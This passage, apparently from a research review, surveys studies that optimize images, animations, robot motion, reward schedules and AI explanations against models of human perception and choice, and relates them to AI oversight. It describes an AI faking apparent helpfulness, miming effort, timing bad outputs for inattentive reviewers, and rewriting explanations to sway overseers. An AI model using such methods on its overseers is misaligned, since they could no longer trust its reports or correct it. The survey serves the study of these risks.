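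Memory was a bigger obstacle. Their program for the thermometer example took 1,000 samples of 300 steps each, so estimating one belief required 300,000 steps. Differentiating a program normally means storing the result of every step, and in the vision models each step involves rendering a scene. The researchers avoided the storage by running the particle's motion backwards:

old scene = new scene − ε × new velocity

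old velocity = new velocity − ε × slope at the old scene

The program can recover each earlier step when needed, with some extra computation. Each illusion took minutes on a single graphics card.

### Erasers, tables and faces

For the colour illusions, the optimizer adjusts the light and the colours of two kinds of pencil eraser. It renders the scene, lets the model infer the colours and tries to make this score as low as possible:

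loss = −|true colour 1 − inferred colour 1| − |true colour 2 − inferred colour 2|

A grey eraser that the model mistakes for the yellow one in the table would contribute −0.3, and a correct inference 0. An extra term favours scenes in which the two colours differ, which makes the pictures more interesting. Because the optimizer changes the scene and not individual pixels, every result shows a scene that could exist, and the optimizer can't succeed by adding meaningless noise.

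The table illusions depend on perspective. A large table far away can have the same outline in an image as a small one nearby, and the model's prior favours tables of ordinary size. The optimizer moves the tables and the camera so that one table seems closer to the centre of the scene than it is. In one result, two tables stand far apart but appear to be stacked.

For faces, the researchers wanted an expression that seems to change when the light moves. Their model combines a standard set of three-dimensional face shapes with a light from an unknown direction. The optimizer looks for a face whose inferred expression differs as much as possible between light from one side and light from the opposite side:

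loss = −(expression inferred in the first light − expression inferred in the second light)²

The face itself stays the same, so at least one of the two inferences must be wrong if they differ.

### What people saw

Chandra and colleagues tested only the colour illusions on a panel of viewers. They ran the search from 30 random starting points, and most runs ended in one of three kinds of illusion. They picked two examples of each kind by hand. Sixty people looked at these six pictures, mixed with controls that had scored poorly in the model, and used a colour picker to choose the colours of the erasers. A display showed their choices in neutral light as they worked.

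The researchers excluded 25 participants who failed attention checks. The remaining 35 gave similar answers for the controls, with small differences in how strong the colours were. For the illusions, they reported widely different hues, and some were very confident.

This is roughly what the researchers expected. The model has a single prior about light, so it should predict the mistakes of viewers whose expectations match that prior, while other viewers see the true colours. The results show that people disagree about these pictures, but that is a weak test of the model. A stronger test would check whether the viewers who were wrong saw the colours that the model inferred. The controls may also have had more ordinary lighting, in which case any strangely lit scene might have produced a similar spread of answers.

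Because the researchers hand-picked the pictures, the experiment can't show how often the search succeeds. They could see the illusions themselves, so they may have favoured pictures that already worked on them. This doesn't invalidate the participants' answers, because the researchers chose the pictures before the participants saw them.

No panel judged the tables, so the claim that they fool people rests on the researchers' own impressions. The claim about the faces does too, but the researchers did estimate a success rate. They ran the search 100 times and found about 10% of the results compelling. The three best also worked as 3D-printed objects under a flashlight. But the researchers knew what effect to look for, and "compelling" is a loose standard.

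They most often traced the failures to differences between the model and human vision. The model is more accurate than people in unusual lighting, which explains why the search missed illusions that would have worked, but not why the pictures it chose looked unconvincing. Some of those pictures may have been artifacts of the model, and for others the search may have found no large error to exploit. The face shapes came mostly from Europeans, and the rendering ignored shadows, which spoiled some of the printed versions.

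A success rate of 10% would still matter if an optimizer could make many attempts. If each output has an independent 10% chance of working, at least one of ten will work 65% of the time. The model alone can't identify which outputs work, because it may predict that all ten will. Chandra and colleagues identified the successful ones by looking at the outputs themselves.

### Larger tests with image generators

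*The Art of Deception* (Gomez-Villa, Wang and colleagues, 2024) later tested generated illusions on people more systematically. It used a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into a picture in many small steps. Running such a network backwards on known illusions shifted the colours much as human perception does. For example, a grey square on a white background looks darker to people than an identical square on black, and it also became darker in the network's intermediate steps.

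To create new illusions, they placed identical patches in a half-finished picture and used gradients to change the picture until the network's version of the patches differed in colour. They then pasted the original patches back in, so the patches in the final picture were identical.

Fifteen observers judged 40 of these pictures and 40 controls on a monitor in a dark room. They said the patches differed in 64% of the illusions and 13% of the controls. These judgments are much stronger evidence than the researchers' own impressions, but they don't confirm that each patch shifted in the predicted direction, because the observers reported only whether the patches differed. The network had no explicit model of light and surfaces.

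*Evaluating Model Perception of Color Illusions in Photorealistic Scenes* (2024) replaced expert judgement with votes. Its dataset contains 19,000 generated pictures, and five of 241 participants checked each one. A picture counted as an illusion if at least four were deceived, and as a control if all five answered correctly. Voting makes the selection less subjective, but five votes are too few to rule out chance. If people guessed at random between two answers, about 19% of pictures would pass as illusions.

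### Adversarial examples shown to people

Chandra and colleagues chose Bayesian models partly because adversarial examples for neural networks seemed to have so little effect on people. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) provided the best evidence of an effect at the time. It appears to be the first report of the experiment with upside-down alterations as controls. The researchers optimized each picture against ten networks at once and added a layer that blurred the picture toward its edges, as the eye does, so that the search wouldn't rely on details people couldn't see.

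Viewers saw each picture for 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random patterns. In one condition, neither answer was right. For example, viewers might see an aeroplane altered to make the networks classify it as a dog, and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the answer favoured by the alteration more than half the time, so the alteration did more than make the picture harder to see. This bias was statistically clear in quick responses but not in slow ones.

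The alterations affected people much less than machines. They succeeded 57% to 89% of the time in two networks that the search had not used. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* reports that they raised people's error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points over the upside-down controls.

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked instead whether people could guess how a network had labelled a picture. Many of the pictures were abstract patterns that a network confidently labelled as objects, such as a golden blob labelled "bagel". When 200 people chose between the network's label and a random one from the same set, they picked the network's label 74% of the time. Most still favoured it when the alternative was the network's second-ranked label, such as "pretzel" for the golden blob.

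People matched the network less often when they had more labels to choose from. With all 48 labels available at once, 88% of people matched it more often than chance. But chance is only one correct answer in 48, so matching the network on two pictures would be enough to count towards that 88%.

*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* argues that the agreement between people and networks mostly reflects educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour. A person who has to call an orange blob either a bagel or a pinwheel can choose "bagel" without seeing one. When the researchers controlled for the choice of pictures and labels, agreement fell to nearly chance. An overseer who can guess a machine's mistake would therefore not necessarily make the same mistake.

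### Networks trained to resist alterations

The largest effects come from networks that have undergone adversarial training, in which developers alter each picture to mislead the network and then teach it to give the right label anyway. The resulting network, called robust, is harder to fool with small changes, so an optimizer has to make changes that matter more.

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used robust and standard versions of the same network to alter photographs. They limited the change to 30, measured as the square root of the sum of squared changes to the 150,528 numbers in a picture. Two ordinary photographs typically differ by about 130, and people still recognize objects reliably after random changes of up to 30. Participants saw each altered picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of nine animal categories.

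| Model used in the search | Change per number, on a scale of 255 | Viewing time | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten standard networks with a blurring layer | At most 32 | 63–71 ms | 4 to 9 percentage points more errors than with controls |
| Several networks together | At most 2 to 16 | Unlimited | 3 to 7 points above chance when choosing between two versions of a picture |
| One standard network | About 20 | 200 ms | Almost none |
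| The robust version of that network | About 20 | 200 ms | 60% chose the intended category (11% by chance) |

The first two rows come from the experiments in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, and the last two from the test by Gaziv and colleagues. The figure of 20 assumes that the change is spread evenly over the picture.

When the robust network was used only to hide the original category, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched it. The results were similar for viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so they don't depend on the very brief flashes used in 2018. People still chose the intended category 55% of the time when the starting pictures were photographs collected from the internet and social media, so the effect doesn't require a specially chosen starting picture.

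The second and third rows of the table seem to conflict, since standard networks influenced people in one experiment and not in the other. This is probably because the experiments asked different questions. People who see a clear photograph of a frog and have nine categories to choose from answer "frog". But people who have to choose which of two altered versions of an omelette is more cat-like can't give the obvious answer, "omelette", so a weak influence becomes visible.

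All these images influenced people's answers, but it is harder to say whether people who report the intended category are making a mistake. Changes of this size are visible, and the optimizer may have drawn enough of a dog for "dog" to be a reasonable answer. Elsayed and colleagues addressed this by using alterations that generally didn't change what people saw when they had unlimited time. Gaziv and colleagues tested viewing times only up to 800 milliseconds, so their results don't show what people would answer with unlimited time. They also started some searches from pure noise. People chose the intended category for those images 70% of the time, but the noise had no true category to misread, so only some of these effects are blind spots.

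Such influence can be useful and can outlast the altered pictures. *L-WISE* (2024) used a robust network to select pictures of suitable difficulty for people learning to recognize new categories, and to strengthen the features that identify each category. The learners did better on unaltered pictures and finished their training sooner. The same technique could presumably teach people the wrong features.

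### Pictures that only a network finds identical

Besides being too sensitive to some changes, which adversarial examples exploit, a network can be insensitive to changes that matter a great deal to people. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, searched for this insensitivity with a method that also uses gradients. They started with random noise and adjusted it until a chosen stage of a network responded almost exactly as it did to a real photograph. They call the result a model metamer, after the term for different stimuli that people cannot tell apart.

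If the network ignored only what people ignore, people should recognize the object in the metamer. Groups of about 20 people sorted metamers into 16 categories. They recognized those from early stages of the networks, but their answers were close to chance for those from the last stages of ten standard networks. Many of these late-stage pictures looked like noise. With speech, too, people could no longer identify words that a network still recognized.

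If the score depends only on a late stage of the network, a photograph and its metamer score almost the same, and the gradient does not favour the photograph. An optimizer can therefore ruin an output by replacing it with a metamer, with almost no loss of score. This can happen whenever the optimizer changes something that the overseer model ignores, even without an active search for errors.

Adversarial training made the metamers easier to recognize but didn't solve the problem. It teaches a network to ignore some changes people ignore, but doesn't directly teach it to notice everything they notice.

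### Which models transfer best

Robust training has the clearest effect on transfer. In the tests by Gaziv and colleagues, it turned a network with almost no influence on people into one that could usually steer them to a chosen category. Raising the maximum change used in training from 1 to 3 improved the results, but raising it to 10 made the search less effective for a given amount of change to the image.

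*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) reports a related difference in models of the brain. Using recorded brain scans of people viewing photographs, it found that small changes in robust models followed directions that also matter in the brain. It notes that how such targeted patterns affect actual brain responses is unknown.

Once a network has had this training, its score on a robustness test is a poor guide to how well it agrees with people. Feather and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between robustness and how well people recognized a network's metamers, but it came mostly from the difference between standard and robust networks. Among 25 robust networks, the correlation was 0.31, too weak to distinguish from chance. Reznik and colleagues likewise found no reliable relation between robustness and agreement with people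 in the 17 networks they had not used to make their pictures.

Reznik and colleagues found that robust networks predict people's choices no better than chance on pictures optimized against those networks, yet Gaziv and colleagues succeeded in using robust networks to steer people's choices. The results differ partly because the two groups searched different ranges of pictures. Gaziv's group stayed within a limited distance of a starting picture. Reznik and colleagues searched for disagreements between networks without such a limit, and adversarial training gives a network no direct guidance far from real photographs. The kind of training may also matter. Reznik and colleagues used networks trained against changes limited at each pixel, and Gaziv and colleagues report that such networks steer people significantly less well than those trained against changes limited in total size.

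Agreement among several networks is a more promising sign. Feather and colleagues found that how well other networks recognized a metamer was a good predictor of how well people did, which suggests that many artifacts are specific to one network. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) refines this result using similar pictures, altered in ways that leave a network's response unchanged. Robust networks' accuracy on these pictures correlated strongly with people's, but this was true of only some standard networks.

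A search can also use several networks from the start, which rules out changes that only one of them responds to. In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025), other networks recognized an average of 42% of late-stage metamers made with groups of networks, compared with less than 20% in most earlier experiments. Elsayed and colleagues also suspected that their ten networks and the blurring layer were important, but this rests on weak evidence, since they judged it by how one picture of a cat looked as they removed each component.

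The role of attention to shape is less certain. In the image-manipulation study, people preferred the alterations made by a kind of network that relies more on shape and less on texture. Those alterations tend to follow the edges of objects. But Feather and colleagues found that training networks to rely less on texture did not make their metamers easier for people to recognize.

Predicting brain activity well doesn't guarantee transfer either. Feather and colleagues included networks that ranked first, second and fourth on a test of how well models predict the responses of brain cells, but people still couldn't recognize the metamers generated from those networks' late stages. An overseer model could pass a similar test on ordinary data and fail in the same way when an AI system is optimized against it.

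None of these studies compares a Bayesian model with a robust network on the same task. Bayesian models have the advantage of showing researchers which assumption produced an error, such as an expectation of daylight, but they cover only the limited kinds of scene that someone has programmed. Networks work on almost any photograph, and they now produce strong effects under viewing conditions much closer to normal, which weakens the original reason for preferring Bayesian models.

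The tasks in all these experiments concern colours, sizes, expressions and familiar objects, while an overseer usually has to judge whether something is good. Elsayed and colleagues suggested that someone might alter a politician's photograph to make the person seem more or less trustworthy. Five years later, *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* still listed this as an open question, having shown only that an alteration can make a picture seem slightly more like a cat.

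## Behaviour optimized to persuade a model of a social observer

An optimizer can choose actions to shape what viewers conclude about somebody's motives, much as the illusion searches targeted the perceived colour of an eraser. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (Chandra, Li and colleagues, 2023) did this for short animations. Inverse planning infers a goal from actions, while inverse inverse planning searches for actions that will lead an observer to a chosen conclusion. The researchers wanted a tool for storytellers, who already choose their characters' actions for the effect on an audience.

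### A robot and a cheese in a kitchen

Chandra and colleagues' first world is a kitchen floor divided into squares, one of them pink and another green. A robot and a living cube of cheese can each move one square at a time or stay put. The robot can also push the cheese, which is weak, so its own moves succeed only 60% of the time. The world and its observer model come from earlier psychological research, which had checked the model against people's judgements.

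The cheese wants to reach one of the coloured squares. The robot may want one too, and it may also care what happens to the cheese:

robot's reward = reward for its own square − cost of moving + ρ × cheese's reward

The number ρ is 1 or 3 if the robot is helpful, 0 if it is indifferent, and −1 or −3 if it wants to hinder. The observer model considers 30 explanations, because the cheese has two possible goals, the robot has three (pink, green or neither) and ρ has five values. It initially treats them as equally probable, which gives helping a probability of 40%. After each move it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, assuming that the characters are Boltzmann-rational with a β of 2.

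To depict helping, the optimizer adds up the observer model's belief over the whole animation:

score = sum over t of P(ρ > 0 | moves 1 to t)

Summing the belief at each move favours early persuasion. In an animation of 15 moves, a belief of 90% from the first move scores 13.5. If the belief stays at 40% for ten moves and then jumps to 100%, the score is 9.

The optimizer chooses the starting positions, every move, and whether each attempt by the cheese succeeds. It uses beam search, a gradient-free method that builds a sequence one move at a time and keeps only the most promising beginnings. In most of the examples, it kept one beginning for each of 500 random starting positions, and the search took a couple of minutes.

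For comparison, the researchers also let the characters pursue their goals without optimizing for the observer model. In one such animation, the robot's goal is to help the cheese, but the cheese reaches the pink square without it. The robot goes to the green square instead, and the observer model can't tell whether it is helpful or indifferent. In the optimized version, the robot pushes the cheese to the pink square and steps back. In the animation optimized to show hindering, the robot pushes the cheese into a corner and blocks its way to the green square. The robot never steps onto the green square itself, which would have suggested that it merely wanted to be there.

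### What viewers concluded

The researchers made 20 animations of each relationship with each method. They showed 98 people a random selection and asked whether the robot was helping, hindering or indifferent, or whether it was unclear. The table gives the share of viewers who reported the intended relationship:

| Intended relationship | Optimized animation | Ordinary planning |
|---|---|---|
| Helping | 73% | 6% |
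| Hindering | 62% | 29% |
| Indifference | 73% | 75% |

Optimization did not change the result for indifference because the characters often ignore each other under ordinary planning. This also makes the comparison for helping somewhat unfair, since ordinary planning began from random positions, where the cheese may not have needed help, while the optimizer could choose a situation that made helping obvious. Some of the 67-point gap therefore comes from the choice of situation rather than from how the robot moved.

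The robots in the ordinary animations were planning to help, but hardly anyone noticed. The optimized robot had no plan of its own, since the optimizer selected its moves for how they would look. This staging is part of the hazard, because an overseer who rewarded apparent helpfulness would choose the optimized robot.

These viewers were not badly misled, because the optimized robot does take the cheese where it seems to want to go. But the same search can also produce a false impression. To create a plot twist, Chandra and colleagues rewarded the modelled observer's belief that the robot was helping during the first half of an animation, and its belief that the robot was hindering during the second. The robot pushes the cheese to pink, then keeps pushing until the cheese is trapped against a wall. They did not test the plot twists on people.

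### Miming a heavy load

Gradient descent is used only in a second task, where a hopping figure pulls a box up a hill. The researchers used a differentiable physics simulator to train one controller to pull a light box and another to pull a box five times as heavy. The observer model compares the figure's movements with simulations of both cases to infer the weight. Starting from the best way to pull the light box, the optimizer adjusts the movements to maximize the observer model's confidence that the box is heavy.

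Thirty-five people watched pairs of animations and picked the one with the heavier box:

| Pair | Result |
|---|---|
| Honest figure with heavy box, honest figure with light box | 97% picked the heavy box |
| Mime with light box, honest figure with light box | 95.7% picked the mime |
| Mime with light box, honest figure with heavy box | 68.6% picked the mime |

In the last row, the faked signal beat the honest one. Bayes' rule suggests why. If both weights are equally probable beforehand, the observer's odds are

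P(heavy | movement) / P(light | movement) = P(movement | heavy) / P(movement | light)

A figure with a heavy box moves in whatever way gets it up the hill, and some of those movements would also suit a light box. Suppose its movement has a probability of 0.5 with a heavy box and 0.1 with a light one, which gives odds of 5 to 1 in favour of a heavy box. An exaggerated struggle might have probabilities of only 0.2 and 0.01. The optimizer selects for the odds, so it selects the struggle, which is less typical of heavy boxes but gives odds of 20 to 1.

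This can't be the whole explanation, because the observer model includes only two weights, so it can't represent a box as heavier than the heavy one. People probably extrapolated from the amount of struggle. Nearly a third still picked the honest figure, and no participant knew that a figure might be miming.

The result matters for overseers who judge by comparison, such as people who pick the better of two answers to train a language model. Showing an overseer a genuine example beside a fake doesn't necessarily expose the fake, and may lead the overseer to prefer the fake.

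### Explanations the observer model lacked

The original observer model had been tested only on human-designed stories about rational characters. An optimizer can produce any sequence of moves, so Chandra and colleagues had to repair the model before its scores were useful.

The model's most basic gap was that it had no explanation for irrational behaviour. Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the available explanations, even if every one of them is poor. Suppose an odd move has a probability of 0.001 if the robot is helping and 0.00001 if it is hindering. If these are the only explanations and they start out equally probable, the model gives a 99% probability that the robot is helping. The researchers added the possibility that a character picks its moves at random. With five actions available, a random move has a probability of 0.2, so if all three explanations start out equally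 probable, the model now gives a 99.5% probability that the move was random. The researchers also added a term to the score that rewards sequences in which both characters seem rational.

The optimizer also decides whether the cheese's moves succeed, so it could make the cheese fail ten times in a row, which would happen by chance in only about one of every 9,500 sequences of ten moves. The researchers added a penalty that grows as the share of successful moves departs from 60%. The penalty depends only on the overall share, so the optimizer can still make the successes come at convenient moments.

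The model also treated goals as fixed, so early evidence never lost weight. It now allows a 1 in 100,000 chance after each turn that the characters' goals have changed, so old evidence gradually loses weight and the optimizer has to keep supplying more. In one story, the robot's fortunes were supposed to fall and then recover, but the optimizer could have produced the same curve by changing what the robot seemed to want. A penalty on sudden changes in the inferred goals prevents this.

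If nobody repaired its model, an optimizer would spend much of its search on animations that score highly but make no sense to viewers. This gives people some protection, but an AI system could make similar repairs itself by refitting the model to people's reactions. The repairs also help the search find more persuasive animations, and the 73% result came from the repaired model.

### Legible and misleading motion

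Roboticists had run into a similar gap ten years earlier. They call a robot's motion legible if an onlooker can quickly tell where it is going. If a robot reaches for one of two bottles, a straight path is what people expect once they know the goal, but a path that curves away from the other bottle reveals the goal sooner. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, found such paths by following a gradient. Their observer model favours goals for which the path so far is not much of a detour:

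P(goal | path so far) ∝ P(goal) × exp(−extra cost of reaching the goal this way)

The score is the average probability of the robot's real goal along the path, with early moments counting more.

With two goals, this gradient always points away from the wrong one and never falls to zero, so the optimizer keeps bending the path further and the score keeps rising. But people benefit only up to a point. The researchers tested paths with different limits on their cost, collecting 297 usable responses from people who stopped a video once they felt sure of the goal. Legibility improved up to a limit of 40 and then levelled off. In a follow-up with 90 people, those who saw the first half of a path with a limit of 320 were less confident than those who saw one with a limit of 40. They were also more likely to believe that the robot was heading for neither goal, a possibility the observer model didn't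 include.

Dragan and Srinivasa limited the search rather than changing the model. They needed human participants to find the right limit, because the model's score did not indicate it.

The same observer model can also be used to mislead. In *Deceptive robot motion*, Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015) searched for paths that minimize the probability the model assigns to the robot's real goal. With two goals, this produces a legible path towards the wrong one, which turns to the real goal only at the end. In a test with 313 people, this path misled more of them than a path that kept both goals equally likely or one that switched between them, as the model had predicted. But late in the movement, a path drawn by a volunteer, which hovered around the wrong goal, fooled more people than the optimized path did.

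People also adapted. In another study, 51 people watched six attempts at deception and learned the real goal after each one. The exaggerated path fooled everyone in the first round but lost much of its effect by the sixth. A third strategy deceived people in the first round and then chose at random between honest and misleading paths. It produced the most wrong answers overall, apparently because the honest rounds kept people's trust.

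Twelve people played a game against a real robot arm that feinted towards the wrong bottle. Five of them thought the feint was unintentional, and three of those five attributed it to the arm's mechanics, for instance that it had to stretch. Across the whole group, trust in the robot fell.

### Recent observer models

*SLOT-V* (2022) proposed learning observer models from data, since researchers had built the earlier ones by hand. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) assesses robots partly by their legibility, measured as the probability that an observer model assigns to the robot's real goal. If developers optimize motion for the same score, a high score becomes weaker evidence that people understand the robot. The paper's second measure, predictability, is a partial check because exaggerated motion can lower it.

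Tests on people continue to show smaller effects than simulations. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), where a person and a robot control a movement together, legible motion reduced the user's effort by 47% in simulation but by 27% with real users, and the task took 12% longer.

An observer model can also be accurate about something people don't need to know. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, had 45 people walk towards a robot in a narrow hallway. A robot that signalled its destination did no better than one that signalled nothing, because walkers care which side it will pass on. When the robot signalled a side, it and the walker settled on a comfortable passing distance 1.2 to 1.6 seconds before their closest approach, compared with 0.1 seconds when it signalled its destination. The robots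 that signalled a side also did more of the avoiding, which accounts for some of the benefit.

A second group of 45 people did a listening task while they walked. They rated the robots about equally, but they and the robots still settled how to pass each other earlier when the robot's motion signalled a side. Asking overseers for their impressions may therefore not reveal that a system has influenced them.

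*From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues, 2026) presents the newest planner that searches for paths that inform friendly observers and mislead hostile ones. The search samples paths instead of following a gradient, but the paths still become more extreme the longer it runs. The planner can also get a perfect score by staying out of a hostile observer's sight. Yammanuru and colleagues evaluated it only with the observer model and call for more accurate models of human observers.

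### From short animations to complex work

The closest parallel in AI oversight is a person reading a record of an agent's actions to judge whether it is trying to help. That person infers a motive from behaviour, as the kitchen viewers did, and an agent could choose actions that look helpful. To persuade someone that a long computer program is correct, an optimizer would instead need a model of how that person checks the program, and none of these studies contains one.

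The kitchen method would also be hard to scale. It considers every explanation exactly, so the computation grows with the number of situations, characters and explanations and with the length of the story. Chandra and colleagues expect approximations to help, and cite a neural network that infers goals about 10,000 times faster than a Bayesian model, with roughly 10% lower accuracy. But they suspect that it would match people poorly on surprising stories, the kind an optimizer tends to produce. A faster observer model may therefore have more artifacts.

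Overseers can ask questions, repeat a test or look at the result, while the kitchen viewers could only watch. But those viewers saw every move on a small grid, and the overseer of a long task may see only a summary. The people who learned to distrust the exaggerated path found out the truth within moments. Someone who approves a policy proposal may wait years to find out whether it worked, and may never learn that its author chose the arguments for their effect.

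There is little direct evidence about supervisors. According to *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025), legible motion can draw more informative feedback from a robot's human supervisors, but its detailed effects on feedback quality remain largely unexplored.

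## Steering real decisions with models fitted to human choices

The kitchen viewers only reported an impression. Other experiments tested whether a program with a model of people could change their choices, sometimes with their earnings at stake. Such experiments are rare. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, went through a list of 9,275 papers on adversarial examples from 2021 onwards and found nine that dealt meaningfully with human factors.

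### Two squares and fifty rewards

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) used a game in which a player chooses between two squares 100 times and earns one cent for each smiley face. Before each choice, a program decides whether each square pays, but the player sees the result only for the square they pick. The program must assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, and its goal is to make the player pick one square, the target, as often as possible.

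The researchers first fitted a small recurrent neural network to the choices of 484 people who had played without an adversary. The network keeps a numerical summary of the game so far. After each choice, it updates the summary with that choice and its result, then gives the probability that the player will pick each square next.

They then froze this network and trained a second program, the adversary, to exploit it. The adversary received the network's summary, placed the next rewards and earned a point whenever the network picked the target. Training took hundreds of thousands of steps, which would have been impractical with people. The adversary learned by trial and error and didn't use the network's gradients, although the network was differentiable.

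Finally, 157 new people played against the adversary. The fitted network followed each person's choices and kept its summary up to date, so the adversary could use it to place the next rewards. People chose the target 70% of the time, compared with 76.4% for the fitted network. Placing the rewards at random would favour neither square, so 50% is the natural baseline, and transfer is

(70 − 50) / (76.4 − 50) ≈ 0.76

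About three quarters of the predicted effect was therefore real. The rest may be an artifact of the model, but Dezfouli and colleagues point out that the people who supplied the original choices may have differed from the people tested.

To find out how the adversary worked, the researchers watched it play against the fitted network. It put rewards on the target when the player was likely to collect them, and on the other square when the player was likely to miss them. It often began with a run of rewards on the target and then rewarded that square only occasionally, which saved rewards for later. When some simulated players tried the other square, found nothing and went straight back to the target, the adversary placed a reward on the square they had just left. It is reasonable to avoid a square that never seems to give a reward, but the adversary had chosen what the players saw, so their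 evidence was not a fair sample.

### A model of the wrong learner

Dezfouli and colleagues repeated the procedure with simulated players that used Q-learning, a simple explicit model of how people learn from rewards. A Q-learner keeps an estimate of each square's value, moves it part of the way towards every new result, and usually picks the square with the higher estimate. The researchers also tried each adversary on the learner it had not trained against:

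| The adversary trained against | Player in the test | Target chosen by the training model | Target chosen in the test | Share of the effect that survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network fitted to people | New people | 76.4% | 70% | 76% |
| Network fitted to Q-learners | Q-learners | 73.8% | 73.4% | 98% |
| Network fitted to Q-learners | Network fitted to people | 73.8% | 58.1% | 34% |
| Network fitted to people | Network fitted to Q-learners | 76.4% | 55.2% | 20% |

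The second row shows that a fitted network can lose almost nothing when its players are simple and consistent. The third suggests that an adversary built on Q-learning would influence people much less than predicted. But no person played against that adversary, so the figure depends on how well the fitted network simulates people.

The game came from a competition that Dan and Loewenstein (2019) announced in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*. They wanted to know whether quantitative models are better tools for biasing choices than psychological rules of thumb. In their own simulations with a Q-learner, the answer depended on having the right model:

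| How the designer placed the rewards | Fixed in advance | Adjusted after each choice |
|---|---|---|
| Optimized for Q-learning | 64% | 70% |
| Optimized for a different model of choice | 53% | 52% |
| Target's rewards first, the other square's last | 55% | – |

Each entry is the share of choices that went to the target. An optimizer with the wrong model did slightly worse than someone using a simple rule and no model.

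The organizers then tested the entries on 3,521 people. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes the winner, a rule of thumb. It rewarded every second choice of the target, then every third, and later every fourth and fifth, so that players always had a pattern to follow. If a player tried the other square, the pattern stopped until they came back. The rule placed most of the other square's rewards at times when the player was unlikely to choose it, or near the end.

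With the winning program, people chose the target 69.8% of the time, more than with any other entry and almost exactly as often as with the adversary of Dezfouli and colleagues. Nobody tested the two on the same group, so the comparison is only approximate. The bias also reduced players' rewards. With the winning program, players who divided their choices fairly evenly found 28 rewards on average, and the rest found 24.6.

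According to *Behind RaCaS*, an account by one of the winners, the idea came from colleagues who tried earlier versions and kept remarking that they had worked out the logic. Q-learning tracks only how much reward each square has given, so a search against a Q-learner would not be guided toward people's weakness for patterns. The winning entry's designers found that weakness by listening to players, so a lack of good models doesn't make people safe from influence. A network fitted to human choices could in principle learn the same weakness from the data.

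### Mistimed attention and misplaced trust

In a second game, Dezfouli and colleagues asked people to press a key when they saw an orange circle but not when they saw a blue triangle. Nine in ten of the 350 shapes were circles. The adversary controlled only the order in which the shapes appeared, and it received no information about the player's responses.

The researchers fitted the model to 770 people who had seen the triangles at random times. The 139 people who faced the adversary made 11.7 errors on average, 23% more than the 9.5 made with a random order. The analysis left out anyone with 32 or more errors, so it doesn't cover the least attentive players. The adversary put more triangles late in the game, when people make more mistakes, but still spread them out, because a cluster would have made players alert again.

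The effect is modest, but the game resembles routine oversight, where a reviewer approves a long series of acceptable outputs and has to stop the occasional bad one. An optimizer could present the bad outputs when the reviewer is paying less attention, without making any of them look better.

The third game measured trust. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units of money and decided how much to invest. The researchers tripled the investment and gave it to the adversary, which chose how much to pay back. They fitted the model to the choices of 232 people who had received random repayments, then trained one adversary to earn as much as possible and another to equalize the two players' total earnings.

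The first adversary repaid generously at the start, cut its repayments sharply once people were investing, and returned nothing in the last round. Against 209 people, it earned significantly more than random repayments did. The second adversary, against 155 people, left a smaller gap between the players' earnings than either the first adversary or random repayments. Both did slightly worse with people than with the fitted model. The method and the model were the same in both cases, so the score the researchers chose alone determined whether the person was exploited or treated fairly.

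*Attractor Inversion* (George, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) examines the first two games with an even smaller network of four internal units. It looks for fixed points, the preferences a network settles into if the same event keeps happening. For a run of unrewarded choices in the two-square game, the fixed point moved from −0.24 under ordinary rewards to +1.11 under the adversary. If these figures are log odds, the probability of picking the same square rose from 44% to 75%. The adversary seems to have changed how players reacted to going unrewarded, as well as what they chose on particular turns.

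Their abstract mentions no new participants and doesn't name the source of the data, so this is best read as a reanalysis, not a second test on people. It also reports that a person's fixed point before the manipulation predicts how susceptible they will be (a correlation of −0.60), and proposes monitoring users for such shifts. The correlation needs checking, because if susceptibility means the change from that initial fixed point, random error in measuring the fixed point would by itself produce a negative correlation.

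### Explanations optimized to change a decision

The closest test of the hazard is *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li and Yin, 2024). The person in this study is an overseer who reads an AI system's recommendation and an explanation of it, then accepts or rejects the recommendation. The optimizer rewrites the explanation using gradients from a model of that person.

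The explanations are numbers that show how much each factor pushed an AI system towards or away from its prediction. If the system predicts that somebody earns more than $50,000, for example, long working hours might have pushed it towards that answer and a low level of education away from it. Two standard methods, LIME and SHAP, calculate these numbers.

Li and Yin first recorded how people responded to explanations of this kind, including some with contributions that the researchers had hidden or exaggerated. Each person made 15 decisions. For each of four tasks, the researchers then trained a small neural network H to predict a person's decision from the case *x*, the recommendation *y* and the explanation *e*. To steer a decision, the optimizer looks for a new explanation *e′* that minimizes

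loss = −log(probability that H(x, y, e′) gives to the wanted decision)

The contributions in *e′* should also add up to a total that supports the recommendation, so that the explanation doesn't openly contradict it. The search takes up to 100 small steps down the gradient and stops early if the loss falls below 0.1, meaning the model gives the wanted decision a probability above 90%. The final explanation is the average of five searches.

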